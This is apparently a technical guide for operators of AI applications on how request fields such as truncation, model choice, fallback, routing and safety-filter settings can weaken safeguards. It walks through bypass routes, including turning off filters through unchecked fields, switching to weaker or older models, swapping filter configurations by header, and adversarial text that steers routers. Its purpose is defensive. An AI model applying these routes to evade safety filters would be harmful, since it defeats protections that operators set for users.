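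Developers usually put their instructions, including safety instructions, at the beginning, and the description of `auto` doesn't exempt them from being dropped. In an older version of the documentation, OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* for the Java library, the server drops items from the middle instead, which would be more likely to preserve the opening instructions. An operator who tested `auto` under the older behavior can't assume that the result still holds.

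OpenAI's Realtime API, which is for live conversations such as phone calls, has a similar mechanism. OpenAI's *Class RealtimeTruncation* describes a model with a 32,000-token context and an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which can hold 28,224 tokens of conversation before the server starts to drop the oldest messages. In the forum thread *What does "auto" truncation in realtime api actually do?*, one user concluded that the server keeps the initial system message, because a related setting refers to "post-instruction" tokens. That reading is reasonable, but it is one user's inference about a different API.

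Truncation may also start earlier than the documentation suggests. In another thread, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that `auto` reduced any conversation above roughly 75,000 tokens to about 72,000, far below the limits of the models they tried. If the report is correct, a caller needs much less text to remove the first messages.

Losing a customer's messages can be dangerous too. If a customer mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation with a food shop, and the server drops that message, the model may later recommend a product with nuts in it. The answer would look normal and have an ordinary stop reason. An operator can avoid this by keeping `truncation` at `disabled`, not letting callers change it, and deciding in its own code what to remove when a conversation gets too long.

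OpenAI also offers compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a compressed version. The compressed items are encrypted, so the operator cannot read them to check whether a safety instruction survived. Sending those instructions again with each request is safer. The operator can test any of these methods by putting a harmless instruction at the start, such as ending every reply with a certain word, and making the conversation long enough to trigger the cut. If the word disappears from the replies, the instruction has probably been lost.

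### Whether more reasoning makes a model safer

Researchers disagree about how reasoning affects safety. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to recognize an attack and recall its safety rules, but also to produce arguments for helping or write something harmful in the reasoning.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers attacked two of the company's reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much computation the models spent on reasoning. For many types of attack, the success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned more, without any training against those attacks. Important exceptions included some harmful requests where the rules left room for interpretation.

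A reply, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found similar benefits in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. But it argued that the OpenAI result depended on an unstated assumption that the attacker cannot see the reasoning. More reasoning made the models less robust when the attacker could see it. This is plausible because each additional step is another chance to reveal harmful information. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of containing the information an attacker wants, 100 steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63%.

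In SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues changed the length of the reasoning directly, using the DeepSeek-R1 family of models. They compared the normal behavior with three alternatives:

- With ZeroThink, they began each response with an empty reasoning section, so the model had to answer at once.
- With LessThink, they supplied a short piece of reasoning saying that the model could answer without much thought.
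- With MoreThink, they stopped the model from ending its reasoning until they had overridden its attempts ten times or it had produced 10,000 reasoning tokens.

All three settings made the models safer than they were by default, and ZeroThink worked best. Both the shortest and the longest reasoning improved safety, so safety does not simply rise or fall with the amount of reasoning. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model without reasoning relies on its safety training, while very long reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect and correct an unsafe plan.

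ZeroThink's advantage may come partly from how SafeChain measures it. SafeChain counts both the reasoning and the final answer as part of a response, and an empty reasoning section can't contain anything harmful. For the normal setting, SafeChain also judges the two parts separately.

| Result | StrongReject (plain requests) | WildJailbreak (disguised requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reasoning, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
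| Unsafe reasoning, unsafe answer | 34.8% | 36.5% |
| Safe reasoning, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Safe reasoning, safe answer | 41.1% | 49.0% |

For more than a fifth of the plain requests, only the reasoning was unsafe. Removing it would make those responses count as safe even if the answers did not change. This would benefit users who can see the reasoning, but would make little difference in an application that hides it.

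The table also shows that unsafe answers were more common when the reasoning was unsafe. On plain requests, 61% of responses with unsafe reasoning had an unsafe answer, compared with 4% of those with safe reasoning. On disguised requests, the figures were 82% and 12%. The reasoning may not have caused the unsafe answers, because a well-disguised request could produce both. The judge, Llama Guard, is another source of error. Its labels matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 responses, after the researchers removed 88 that people found too ambiguous to label.

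In the 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, discussed earlier, turning reasoning off cut the success rate of disguised requests by more than two thirds, which supports the view that reasoning can weaken refusals. Both that result and SafeChain's come from harmful requests to open models. The OpenAI study also covered attacks such as instructions hidden in a web page, where the model has to keep to its original task. More reasoning probably helps against that kind of attack, but its effect on harmful requests seems to depend on the model and on whether anyone can read the reasoning.

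As with temperature, an operator needs to fix the effort level or test every level that callers can choose. Callers can also request a summary of Opus 5's hidden thinking by setting the `display` field, so an operator who wants the reasoning hidden has to control that field too.

### What turning thinking off can break

Turning reasoning off in response to the evidence from SafeChain can cause other failures. When thinking is off, Claude Opus 5 sometimes writes a tool call into its visible text instead of sending it in the structured form that the application recognizes. The tool then never runs, although the response ends normally. Anthropic says this is most common in work that uses tools heavily, such as search.

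Suppose the shop's assistant has a tool that alerts an employee to threats and medical emergencies. If the model writes the tool call as ordinary text, nobody receives the alert, and the customer sees a line of code. The faulty text also stays in the conversation and can affect later answers. Checking the stop reason would not catch this, so the application would have to look for tool names in the visible text.

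Anthropic recommends leaving thinking on and lowering the effort setting to save money. It says Opus 5 does better on most tasks with thinking at low effort than without thinking at a similar cost. For applications that have to keep thinking off, it suggests telling the model that it may write a short sentence before a tool call, that it should say so when no tool fits the request, and that it must not include internal tags in its reply.

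Some models no longer allow the choice, according to Anthropic's troubleshooting guide and Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

| Model | Can a request turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, at effort `high` or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the thinking before a response, at effort `high` or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes, at any effort |
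| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes, and it is off by default |

On Opus 5, a request that turns thinking off and sets the effort to `xhigh` or `max` fails with an error, while Opus 4.8 accepts the same combination. Anthropic checks each request separately, so a conversation with thinking off can fail partway through if someone raises the effort to `xhigh` or `max`. If an operator turns thinking off but lets callers choose the effort, a caller who picks either level will get an error instead of an answer.

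## Choice of model: price, safeguards and fallback

The `model` field determines the price of each token, the quality of the answer, the model's resistance to misuse, which safety classifiers check the request, how long the provider keeps the text and whether the request can turn thinking off. A caller who can change this field can change all of these at once, even if the operator has fixed every other setting.

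### The price of one request

The following table gives the cost of a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* in November 2026 and OpenAI's price list in September 2026.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.00045 |
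| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.009 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $0.018 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $0.036 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $0.045 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 | $75 | $0.0675 |

Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much as Haiku 5.5, and GPT-6 Astra costs 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna. An application that pays $450 a month for a million requests with Haiku would pay $36,000 with Fable. In practice the ratio will vary, because models write answers of different lengths. For prompts of more than 100,000 tokens, Fable costs only 16 times as much per token as Haiku, because Haiku's price rises and Fable's does not.

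Claude Opus 4.1 is an older model but costs almost twice as much as Fable 5.2. An operator who blocks only the newest flagship models would still let callers choose Opus 4.1 while Anthropic offers it.

A caller can also do harm by choosing a cheaper model. If the shop's backend used a visitor's `model` value to choose the model that checks customer reviews, the visitor could pick the weakest one available to check their own review.

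### Data retention

The choice of model can also determine whether the provider stores the conversation. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts and answers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, these agreements do not normally apply to Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. Anthropic keeps the text of requests to these models for at least 30 days, because it can detect some kinds of misuse only by looking at many requests together. For a limited time, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention while Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

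A caller usually can't get around such an agreement just by sending a different model name. Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several companies, marks Fable 5 as unavailable if the account's retention mode does not permit storage, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an organization with zero retention must turn on storage for a workspace, a subdivision of its account, before using Fable there, unless Anthropic has made an exception.

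Anthropic does not normally offer zero retention in a workspace that has access to Fable, so turning on storage creates a risk for other applications in that workspace. If a clinic turns on storage so that its developers can use Fable, and its patients' chat assistant runs in the same workspace, Anthropic will store the patients' messages too. The clinic can avoid this by giving the developers a separate workspace.

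### Aliases and fixed versions

A model name can refer to one fixed version, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, or it can be an alias, which the provider can later point to a different model. The dated name `o4-mini-2025-04-16` refers to a snapshot. In September 2026, the alias `gpt-daybreak-red-latest` pointed to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security specialists that cost $12.50 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. OpenAI says it will point the alias to newer models as it releases them and adjust the price to match.

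An alias can therefore change an application's behavior and costs without a change to its code. For example, if an alias had moved from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the new model's default thinking could have started using up the shop's 500-token cap. The same alias can also lead two customers to different models, because the result depends on each customer's approved access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*.

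A developer can't always tell from a model's name whether the provider might update the model behind it. OpenAI says that snapshots keep a model's performance and behavior consistent, but the only name it lists for GPT-6 Astra, `gpt-6-astra`, has no date.

A fixed model version keeps its weaknesses, so anyone who finds an attack that works on it can keep using that attack until the provider retires the version. Retirement can also break applications that depend on the version. For example, OpenAI will remove `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview` from its API on 1 February 2027, and customers who still use it will need to move to another model by then.

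*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends treating every model update as a security-relevant event and checking afterwards whether the application's safety and privacy protections still work. An operator who uses a fixed version can run these tests before switching, but with an alias, the new model may already be answering customers when the tests begin.

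### Whether newer versions resist misuse better

*JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, and found that attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, especially within the same family. This gives some support for using aliases, which would be easier to recommend if every new version were harder to misuse than the last.

Other measurements show that an update can also make a model less safe. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) ran an automated search three times on each generation of Gemma, Google's family of open models, to develop many different attacks for each model.

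| Model | Attacks that produced harmful content |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 19.0% (± 10.6) |
| Gemma 3 | 33.7% (± 1.3) |
| Gemma 4 | 12.3% (± 4.2) |

Gemma 3 did worse than the other two in every run, although three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. Results also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. Cybercrime was the main weakness in the first three generations. That weakness almost disappeared in Gemma 4, but the figure for misinformation was still 52.8%.

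Commercial models can also become less safe from one version to the next. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used the same attacks on three Claude models. Fable 5 was much more robust than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 lost most of that improvement. *PandaGuard* (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen3 could be less safe than the older Qwen2.5, and that newer models generally varied more in safety than older ones.

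The choice of attacks may explain part of the disagreement. JailMeter used published jailbreak methods, which the developers of later models could have trained against, while the Gemma study searched for new attacks on each model. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the attacks that worked on one Gemma generation also worked on another. A test that reuses old attacks can therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

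The low rate of transfer also makes old models valuable to attackers. An attack developed for Gemma 3 will probably fail on Gemma 4, so an attacker who has such an attack benefits if the application still lets callers select Gemma 3.

A caller who can choose among several models can exploit the weaknesses of each. If three models each comply with 5% of harmful requests, a caller who tries all three gets answers to 5% if the models comply with the same requests, and 15% if there is no overlap. The Claude study points toward the second case, because Opus 4.8 was weakest on operational and technical requests, Fable 5 on informational ones, and Fable 5.1 on requests where persuasion worked.

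Model size also affects risk in two opposite ways. PandaGuard found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer, while JailMeter noted that large models are better at carrying out sophisticated prompts once an attack has bypassed their safety training. A large model may therefore refuse more often but give an attacker more useful answers when it does comply.

For most operators, the best policy is probably to use a fixed model version, test its successor with both old and new attacks, and switch before the old version is retired. They should also stop accepting the old name from callers after the switch.

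### How Anthropic's fallback works

Anthropic uses safety classifiers to check every request to Claude Opus 5 and several other recent models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results. DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that, for cybersecurity, Opus 5 has a probe that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and forwards any request it flags.

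If a classifier stops a request, the API sends a normal response with the stop reason `refusal`. The response usually includes a category, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories.

| Category | What the request might involve | Charge for a refusal before any output |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware or other tools for attacking computers | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
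| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Copying the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request moves to another model automatically unless the user has turned this off. On the API, this happens only if the request includes a `fallbacks` field. With the value `"default"`, the API retries on the model that Anthropic recommends for the refusal category, if there is one. An operator can also name up to three models, which the API tries in order until one accepts the request. Only a classifier's decision triggers the retry, not an overload or rate limit on the first model.

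The operator can name only models that Anthropic permits as fallbacks for the requested model. Anthropic publishes the permitted fallbacks in its Models API, which returns information about each model. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* listed the following fallbacks in October 2026.

| Requested model | Permitted fallback models |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
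| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

The list of permitted fallback targets can change, so an application should read it from the Models API instead of hard-coding it. *Fallbacks*, a guide to the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted target for Fable 5, which was true when Anthropic launched the feature in June.

Each fallback entry can also override the output cap, the thinking settings and the speed for its own attempt. A backend that checks only the main `max_tokens` field would miss a larger cap inside `fallbacks`. For example, a caller could set a main cap of 500 tokens but list Opus 5 in fast mode as the fallback, with a cap of 64,000. A refusal could then lead to an answer costing up to $3.20 instead of about one cent.

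The response names the model that answered. It also records the tokens each model used and contains a block that marks the switch. If every model declines, the caller receives the last refusal. If the classifier stops an answer during streaming, the fallback model continues from the text the caller has already received.

After a switch, the API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the fallback model for about an hour if they include `fallbacks`. This avoids paying for the same refusal on every turn, but the weaker model may then answer harmless questions too, such as a student's request for essay help after a flagged biology question. These later responses don't contain the block that marks a switch, so an operator who counts only those blocks will underestimate how often the weaker model answers. The name of the answering model and the token records give a more reliable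 count.

### Does fallback weaken the safeguards?

Fallback sends a request that one model's classifier has blocked to another model with looser safeguards. Anthropic justifies this by arguing that each model needs safeguards that match its capabilities in each subject. If a weaker model can give an attacker less help, it can answer some requests that would be too risky for a stronger one.

The fallback model can depend on the subject of the request. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research tasks that could lead to significant risk, so it gave Opus 5 biology safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5 and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's. If these classifiers block a virology question sent to Opus 5.5, the question can therefore fall back to Opus 5, while a blocked request for help with an exploit falls back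 from either model to Opus 4.8.

Fallback gives someone with their own API account almost no new access, because they could have named Opus 4.8 in the `model` field from the start. Opus 4.8 also has its own safety systems and may refuse the request again. Requests to extract the model's reasoning have no recommended fallback, so changing the model does not help the caller with those.

The argument still depends on the fallback model being of little use to an attacker, and the evidence for that is less reassuring. The red-team study found Opus 4.8 less robust than Fable 5. It was weakest on operational and technical requests, which probably overlap with the cybersecurity requests that Anthropic sends to it. The most effective family of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 11% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about a 90% chance of succeeding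 at least once. Whether the answers would be dangerous depends on what Opus 4.8 can do, and Anthropic's documentation does not compare how much help the two models give on the same flagged requests.

The objection is stronger for an application whose operator wants a refusal to be final. The operator of a homework assistant for children, for example, has no reason to retry a flagged request on another model. The operator can leave out `fallbacks`, which is off by default on the API, but a backend that copies every field from the visitor's request would let the visitor turn it on. The visitor could also bypass the first model's classifiers by changing `model`.

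Anthropic's reasoning also doesn't apply to a gateway that offers models from many companies, because nobody sets the safeguards for all of those models together, as Anthropic does for its own. PandaGuard found that attacks generally succeeded more often on open models than on commercial ones such as GPT and Claude. A capable open model on the same gateway could therefore be more useful to an attacker than any of Anthropic's permitted fallbacks.

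### Why some refusals cost money

In June 2026, Anthropic did not charge for input when a classifier stopped a request before any output, as *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explained at the model's launch. It now charges for these refusals in the three categories marked in the table above. Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards.

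Someone trying to get past a classifier may need to try many versions of a request. If refusals are free, only the rate limits restrict the number of tries, because refused requests still count toward them. If refusals are charged at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a refused prompt of 2,000 tokens costs two cents, so ten thousand tries would cost $200 and a million would cost $20,000. The charge would hardly stop a determined attacker who needs only one dangerous answer. It matters more to a company that wants to copy a model's reasoning, because it needs a very large number of answers to train its own model.

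Charging for refusals also makes honest users pay for the classifiers' mistakes. As of September 2026, Anthropic says it charges for refusals only in categories where it measures few false alarms. Cybersecurity is not one of them, presumably because defenders' ordinary work often resembles an attack. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer unnecessary safety blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests.

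When fallback is on, a billed refusal adds to the cost of the answer. If Opus 5 answers the 2,000-token request with 500 tokens, the answer costs 2.25 cents, but the total is 4.25 cents if Fable 5.1 first refuses the request in the `bio` category. If a classifier stops an answer partway through, the customer is charged twice in any category, because they also pay for the output the first model had already produced.

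Switching models can also lose the savings from prompt caching, because each model has its own cache. On Opus 5, reading 100,000 cached tokens costs 5 cents, but caching them for the first time costs 62.5 cents. For most of its models, Anthropic refunds the difference after a refusal. An operator who writes their own retry code must claim this refund within five minutes and leave the request text unchanged.

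Operators who set a spending limit should check that it includes charges for refusals. UK AISI's software leaves out charges for refusals that led to a fallback because, according to its guide, the response does not report the refusal's category. Anthropic's current documentation shows the category in such responses, so this gap may be temporary.

In an application, the operator pays the charge, so it doesn't deter the visitor who caused the refusals. The shop needs its own limit on each visitor's refused requests.

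### OpenAI's rerouting and verified access

OpenAI also rerouted high-risk cybersecurity traffic to a weaker model, GPT-5.2, at first when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Customers did not have to turn this on. They could see in their API logs which model had answered, and could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

OpenAI says it can temporarily withdraw API access to its current cybersecurity models if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Requests then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. Customers with zero data retention can also receive this error for a single suspicious request.

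One user's behavior poses a greater risk to the rest of an organization under OpenAI's system than under Anthropic's. Anthropic's system responds to a flagged request with a refusal or a weaker model for that conversation. OpenAI can withdraw access from the whole organization if the organization does not send a separate `safety_identifier` for each user. If it does, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. The backend has to set the identifier itself, since a caller who could choose it might send another person's and get that person blocked.

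OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for approved security professionals through a program called Daybreak, which has two access levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as code review and incident response, and Daybreak Red also covers authorized attacks on systems to test their security. OpenAI set out these rules in November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
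| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

A company with Daybreak Blue that changes `model` from `gpt-6-sol` to a newer Sol model will therefore get more refusals, even though its approval has not changed. As at Anthropic, the more capable model has tighter rules.

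A request can select its level of access with the field `access_programs.cyber`, which takes the values `standard`, `daybreak_blue` and `daybreak_red`. Sending `daybreak_red` does not help a caller whose organization and project lack approval. In an approved project, a request that omits the field gets the most permissive level available to the project on older models, and standard safeguards from GPT-6.1 Terra onward. A backend that removes the field from every request could therefore still give callers fewer refusals on an older model, so setting it to `standard` is safer.

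OpenAI prohibits using Daybreak in products for customers or other outside users. If an approved company also runs a public chat assistant, it should put the assistant in a separate project without Daybreak access. Verification alone would not protect the company against a stolen key, because the thief's requests would come from an approved project. OpenAI therefore also requires a list of permitted network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber.

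Anthropic has verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Some verified organizations can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer restrictions, according to The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. Models with different names can thus differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

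Access can also depend on the product. Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, a Turkish news report, says that Claude Enterprise customers need no verification to use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws. A tool with one narrow purpose can be misused in fewer ways than a general API.

### When a router chooses the model

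Some applications use a router to choose a model from the text of the request, instead of letting callers name one. A typical router scores each request for difficulty and sends those above a threshold to a strong, expensive model and the rest to a weak, cheap one. One commercial router provider claimed savings of up to 98%, and another claimed a tenfold reduction in cost.

If a fraction *f* of requests goes to the strong model, the average cost is

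$$c = (1-f)\,c_{\text{weak}} + f\,c_{\text{strong}}$$

If a router sent 10% of requests to GPT-6 Astra and the rest to GPT-6 Luna, the 2,000-token request from the price table would cost about 0.49 cents on average. Sending every request to Astra would cost 4.5 cents per request, roughly nine times as much.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rerouting LLM Routers* that callers can influence this choice without access to the `model` field. They found short sequences of text that made a router send almost any request to the strong model without reducing the quality of the answers. The sequences also worked on routers the researchers had not used to develop them, including commercial ones. Telling the router to treat a question as complex did not work well.

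An attacker could use this to raise an operator's costs. In the example above, if 5% of the traffic came from someone whose requests always reached Astra, the average cost would rise by about 41%. A customer could also use it to get a better model than they paid for. If the application charged one cent per request and the same request to Astra cost 4.5 cents, the customer would save 3.5 cents each time at the operator's expense.

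As with the prompts that prolong reasoning, a filter for improbable text can catch the simplest sequences. Shafran and colleagues evaded this filter with sequences that more closely resembled ordinary language. They also suggest looking for users whose requests reach the strong model unusually often. This check does not depend on recognizing the text, but it could flag customers who ask hard questions, and an attacker could spread requests over several accounts. A cap on each user's spending on the strong model would limit the loss even if the operator could not tell attackers from those customers.

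Anthropic's fallback also chooses a model based on the text, and outsiders can influence it in the opposite direction. The classifiers read web pages and files as well as the user's message, so a document with flagged content can cause a switch to a weaker model, or a refusal if fallback is off. An operator whose assistant reads outside documents should therefore record which model gave each answer, because a document the user never saw may have caused a sudden drop in quality.

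## Safety filters that a request can configure

Anthropic sets the strictness of the classifiers behind its fallback system. Other platforms let customers adjust safety filters, and some accept the adjustment in the request itself. A caller's control over the filter depends on where the platform keeps the setting. It may be in a field of the request, in the deployment (the copy of a model that a customer has set up under its own name), or in an access policy (a rule that the platform applies to requests before any model runs).

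### Gemini: thresholds in the request

Google's Gemini API has a `safety_settings` field, where the caller can set a blocking threshold for a category of harm. Google's *Safety settings* lists five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreak prompts. The filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the threshold determines which ratings cause the filter to block the text.

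| Threshold | Ratings blocked |
|---|---|
| `off` | None |
| `block_only_high` | High |
| `block_medium_and_above` | Medium and high |
| `block_low_and_above` | Low, medium and high |

If the filter blocks the prompt or the answer, the request fails with an error and the caller doesn't receive the blocked text. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the default is `off` in every category. Google says these models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. In July 2024, Google blocked content rated medium or high in all categories unless the request said otherwise. By November 2025, it had changed the default to no blocking for its newer stable models. A request can't turn off the built-in protections against the worst harms, such as content that endangers children.

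With these defaults, a visitor who can edit `safety_settings` can only tighten a filter that the operator has left at its default. If the operator has turned a filter on, however, the visitor can turn it off. For example, a homework assistant for children might block dangerous content from a low rating upward. If the assistant passes the visitor's fields to Google unchecked, the visitor can set that category back to `off`. The model may still refuse the request, but the operator has lost the second layer of protection it added.

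Some developers set the thresholds in code that runs on the user's device, so someone who modifies the app could try to send different values. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for its Firebase app toolkit, has examples that do this in a Unity game or a mobile app.

A threshold on probability can also miss rare but serious harm. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The filter might rate the first as more likely to be unsafe, although many people would find the second more severe. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the version of Gemini sold through Google Cloud scores severity as well as probability and by default blocks a text if either score reaches the threshold. An operator who moves from one API to the other can therefore get different results with the same threshold.

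Google Cloud also has a `BLOCK_NONE` setting, which blocks nothing but still returns the scores, so an operator can apply its own rules. Google restricts this setting to some customers. The default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward is `OFF`, which returns no scores, but one part of the same documentation still lists the older default of blocking medium and high ratings. An operator that needs a particular threshold should set it explicitly.

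### Mistral: from a safety prompt to guardrails

Mistral, a French AI company, used to offer a simpler switch. If a request set `safe_prompt` to true, Mistral put a short instruction before the conversation, which began "Always assist with care, respect, and truth." Because this was an instruction to the model rather than a separate filter, its effect depended on how well the model followed it. Mistral's *Safe Prompt* now marks the field as deprecated and recommends guardrails instead, which is the term Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon all use for a set of filter rules.

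Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a `guardrails` field in which the caller sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category. A separate moderation model scores the prompt, and a score above the threshold blocks the request. In Mistral's example, the threshold for sexual content is 0.1 and a prompt scores 0.3, so the API returns an error. If the caller raised the threshold to 0.5, the same prompt would not be blocked, and a threshold of 1 disables the category.

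The guardrails check only the input. A harmless-looking prompt can still lead to a harmful answer, so an operator who wants to check answers has to send them to Mistral's moderation service separately. The caller can also set `block_on_error`, which determines whether the API blocks a request when the moderation model fails. If it is false, every prompt presumably gets through during a moderation outage.

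Developers can attach guardrails to an agent (a preconfigured assistant), and its conversations inherit them. But a request that starts or continues a conversation can override the inherited guardrails with its own, so an operator who has configured the agent still has to control the guardrails field in each request.

### Microsoft: a choice among existing configurations

Microsoft attaches filter settings to the deployment. In Foundry, its platform for hosted models, the default filter covers violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and it blocks prompts and answers of medium or high severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every customer can make the filter stricter or relax it to block only high-severity content. They can also turn off the detector for jailbreak prompts. Turning off the four main filters, or having them label content without blocking it, requires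 Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says it isn't currently possible to become one.

Within the customer's organization, Microsoft requires the Account Owner role or higher to configure the filters. But a caller can replace the deployment's filter configuration for a single request, without editing it, by naming another configuration in the `x-policy-id` header. If the named configuration doesn't exist, the request fails. The header is unavailable for requests with images, and the default filter applies to them.

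The header lets callers choose only among configurations that an administrator has already created, so the risk depends on the most lenient one. Suppose a company has a strict filter for its public assistant and a lenient one for its fraud investigators, both in the same Azure resource. Someone who can set the header on the assistant's requests can switch to the investigators' filter. Keeping the two in separate resources should prevent this, because Microsoft stores configurations separately for each resource.

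The shop's backend from the first section copies only the JSON body of the visitor's request, so it would not forward this header. A gateway that also forwards headers would pass it on, even if it allowed only approved body fields, which was the remedy for the shop.

According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent's guardrail fully replaces that of the model it uses. If the agent's guardrail covers only the user's message and the final answer, the agent's tool calls aren't scanned for violence, even when the model's guardrail includes that scan. The same documentation labels the "Low" threshold as least restrictive, but it is the strictest because it flags everything from low severity upward. An administrator who relied on the label could weaken a filter while trying to tighten it.

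Organizations can also require a minimum level of filtering across all their deployments. Azure Policy, Microsoft's system for enforcing company-wide settings, has a preview rule that does this for model answers.

### Bedrock: a filter the access policy requires

On Amazon Bedrock, a request can name a guardrail, but the field is optional. The standard permissions in AWS's *Set up permissions to use Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* let a user call a model without one. In March 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gave administrators a way to change that. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition for access policies that tests which guardrail a request names. A shortened rule for the web shop might look like this:

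```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "bedrock:InvokeModel",
    "bedrock:InvokeModelWithResponseStream"
  ],
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "bedrock:GuardrailIdentifier":
        "arn:aws:bedrock:us-east-1:111122223333:guardrail/shopfilter:1"
    }
  }
}
```

The long string identifies version 1 of a guardrail named `shopfilter`. If the backend sends "Where is my parcel?" and names this guardrail, the rule does not apply, and a separate rule granting access to the model lets the request continue. The guardrail checks the question, then checks the model's answer before the shop receives it.

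If someone sends the same question without naming a guardrail, the identifier doesn't match and AWS rejects the request with an "access denied" error, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces IAM Policy-based enforcement to deliver safe AI interactions* (2025) explains. The rule checks only the guardrail's identity, so it makes no difference that the question is harmless. A request that named a more lenient guardrail would fail in the same way.

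A numbered version of a guardrail can't be edited. Without the version number, someone with permission to update guardrails might weaken the filter while keeping its name.

Bedrock lets callers tag parts of the input so that the guardrail checks only those parts. This saves money when most of a prompt is a document that the operator has already checked. But a caller could follow the rule by naming the required guardrail, then tag only a harmless sentence and leave the rest of the prompt unchecked.

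AWS closed this gap with central enforcement, which became generally available in April 2026. An administrator can attach a guardrail to an account or a whole organization, and Bedrock applies it even if the request names none. If the organization, the account and the request each specify a guardrail, all three apply, and the strictest setting takes effect where they overlap (AWS, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements*, 2026), so a caller can add protection but not remove it.

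To have the guardrail check the whole input, the administrator must set the policy to ignore the caller's tags. AWS's tutorial includes this instruction, but its sample policy uses the value `honor`, which follows the tags. Anyone who copies the sample unchanged lets callers limit what the guardrail checks. The administrator must also configure the guardrail in every region where it should apply, because a guardrail enforced only in Virginia does not protect requests sent to Frankfurt.

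Enforcement guarantees that the filter runs, but the filter can still misclassify content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) claims that guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, which means that, at best, about one in eight still gets through.

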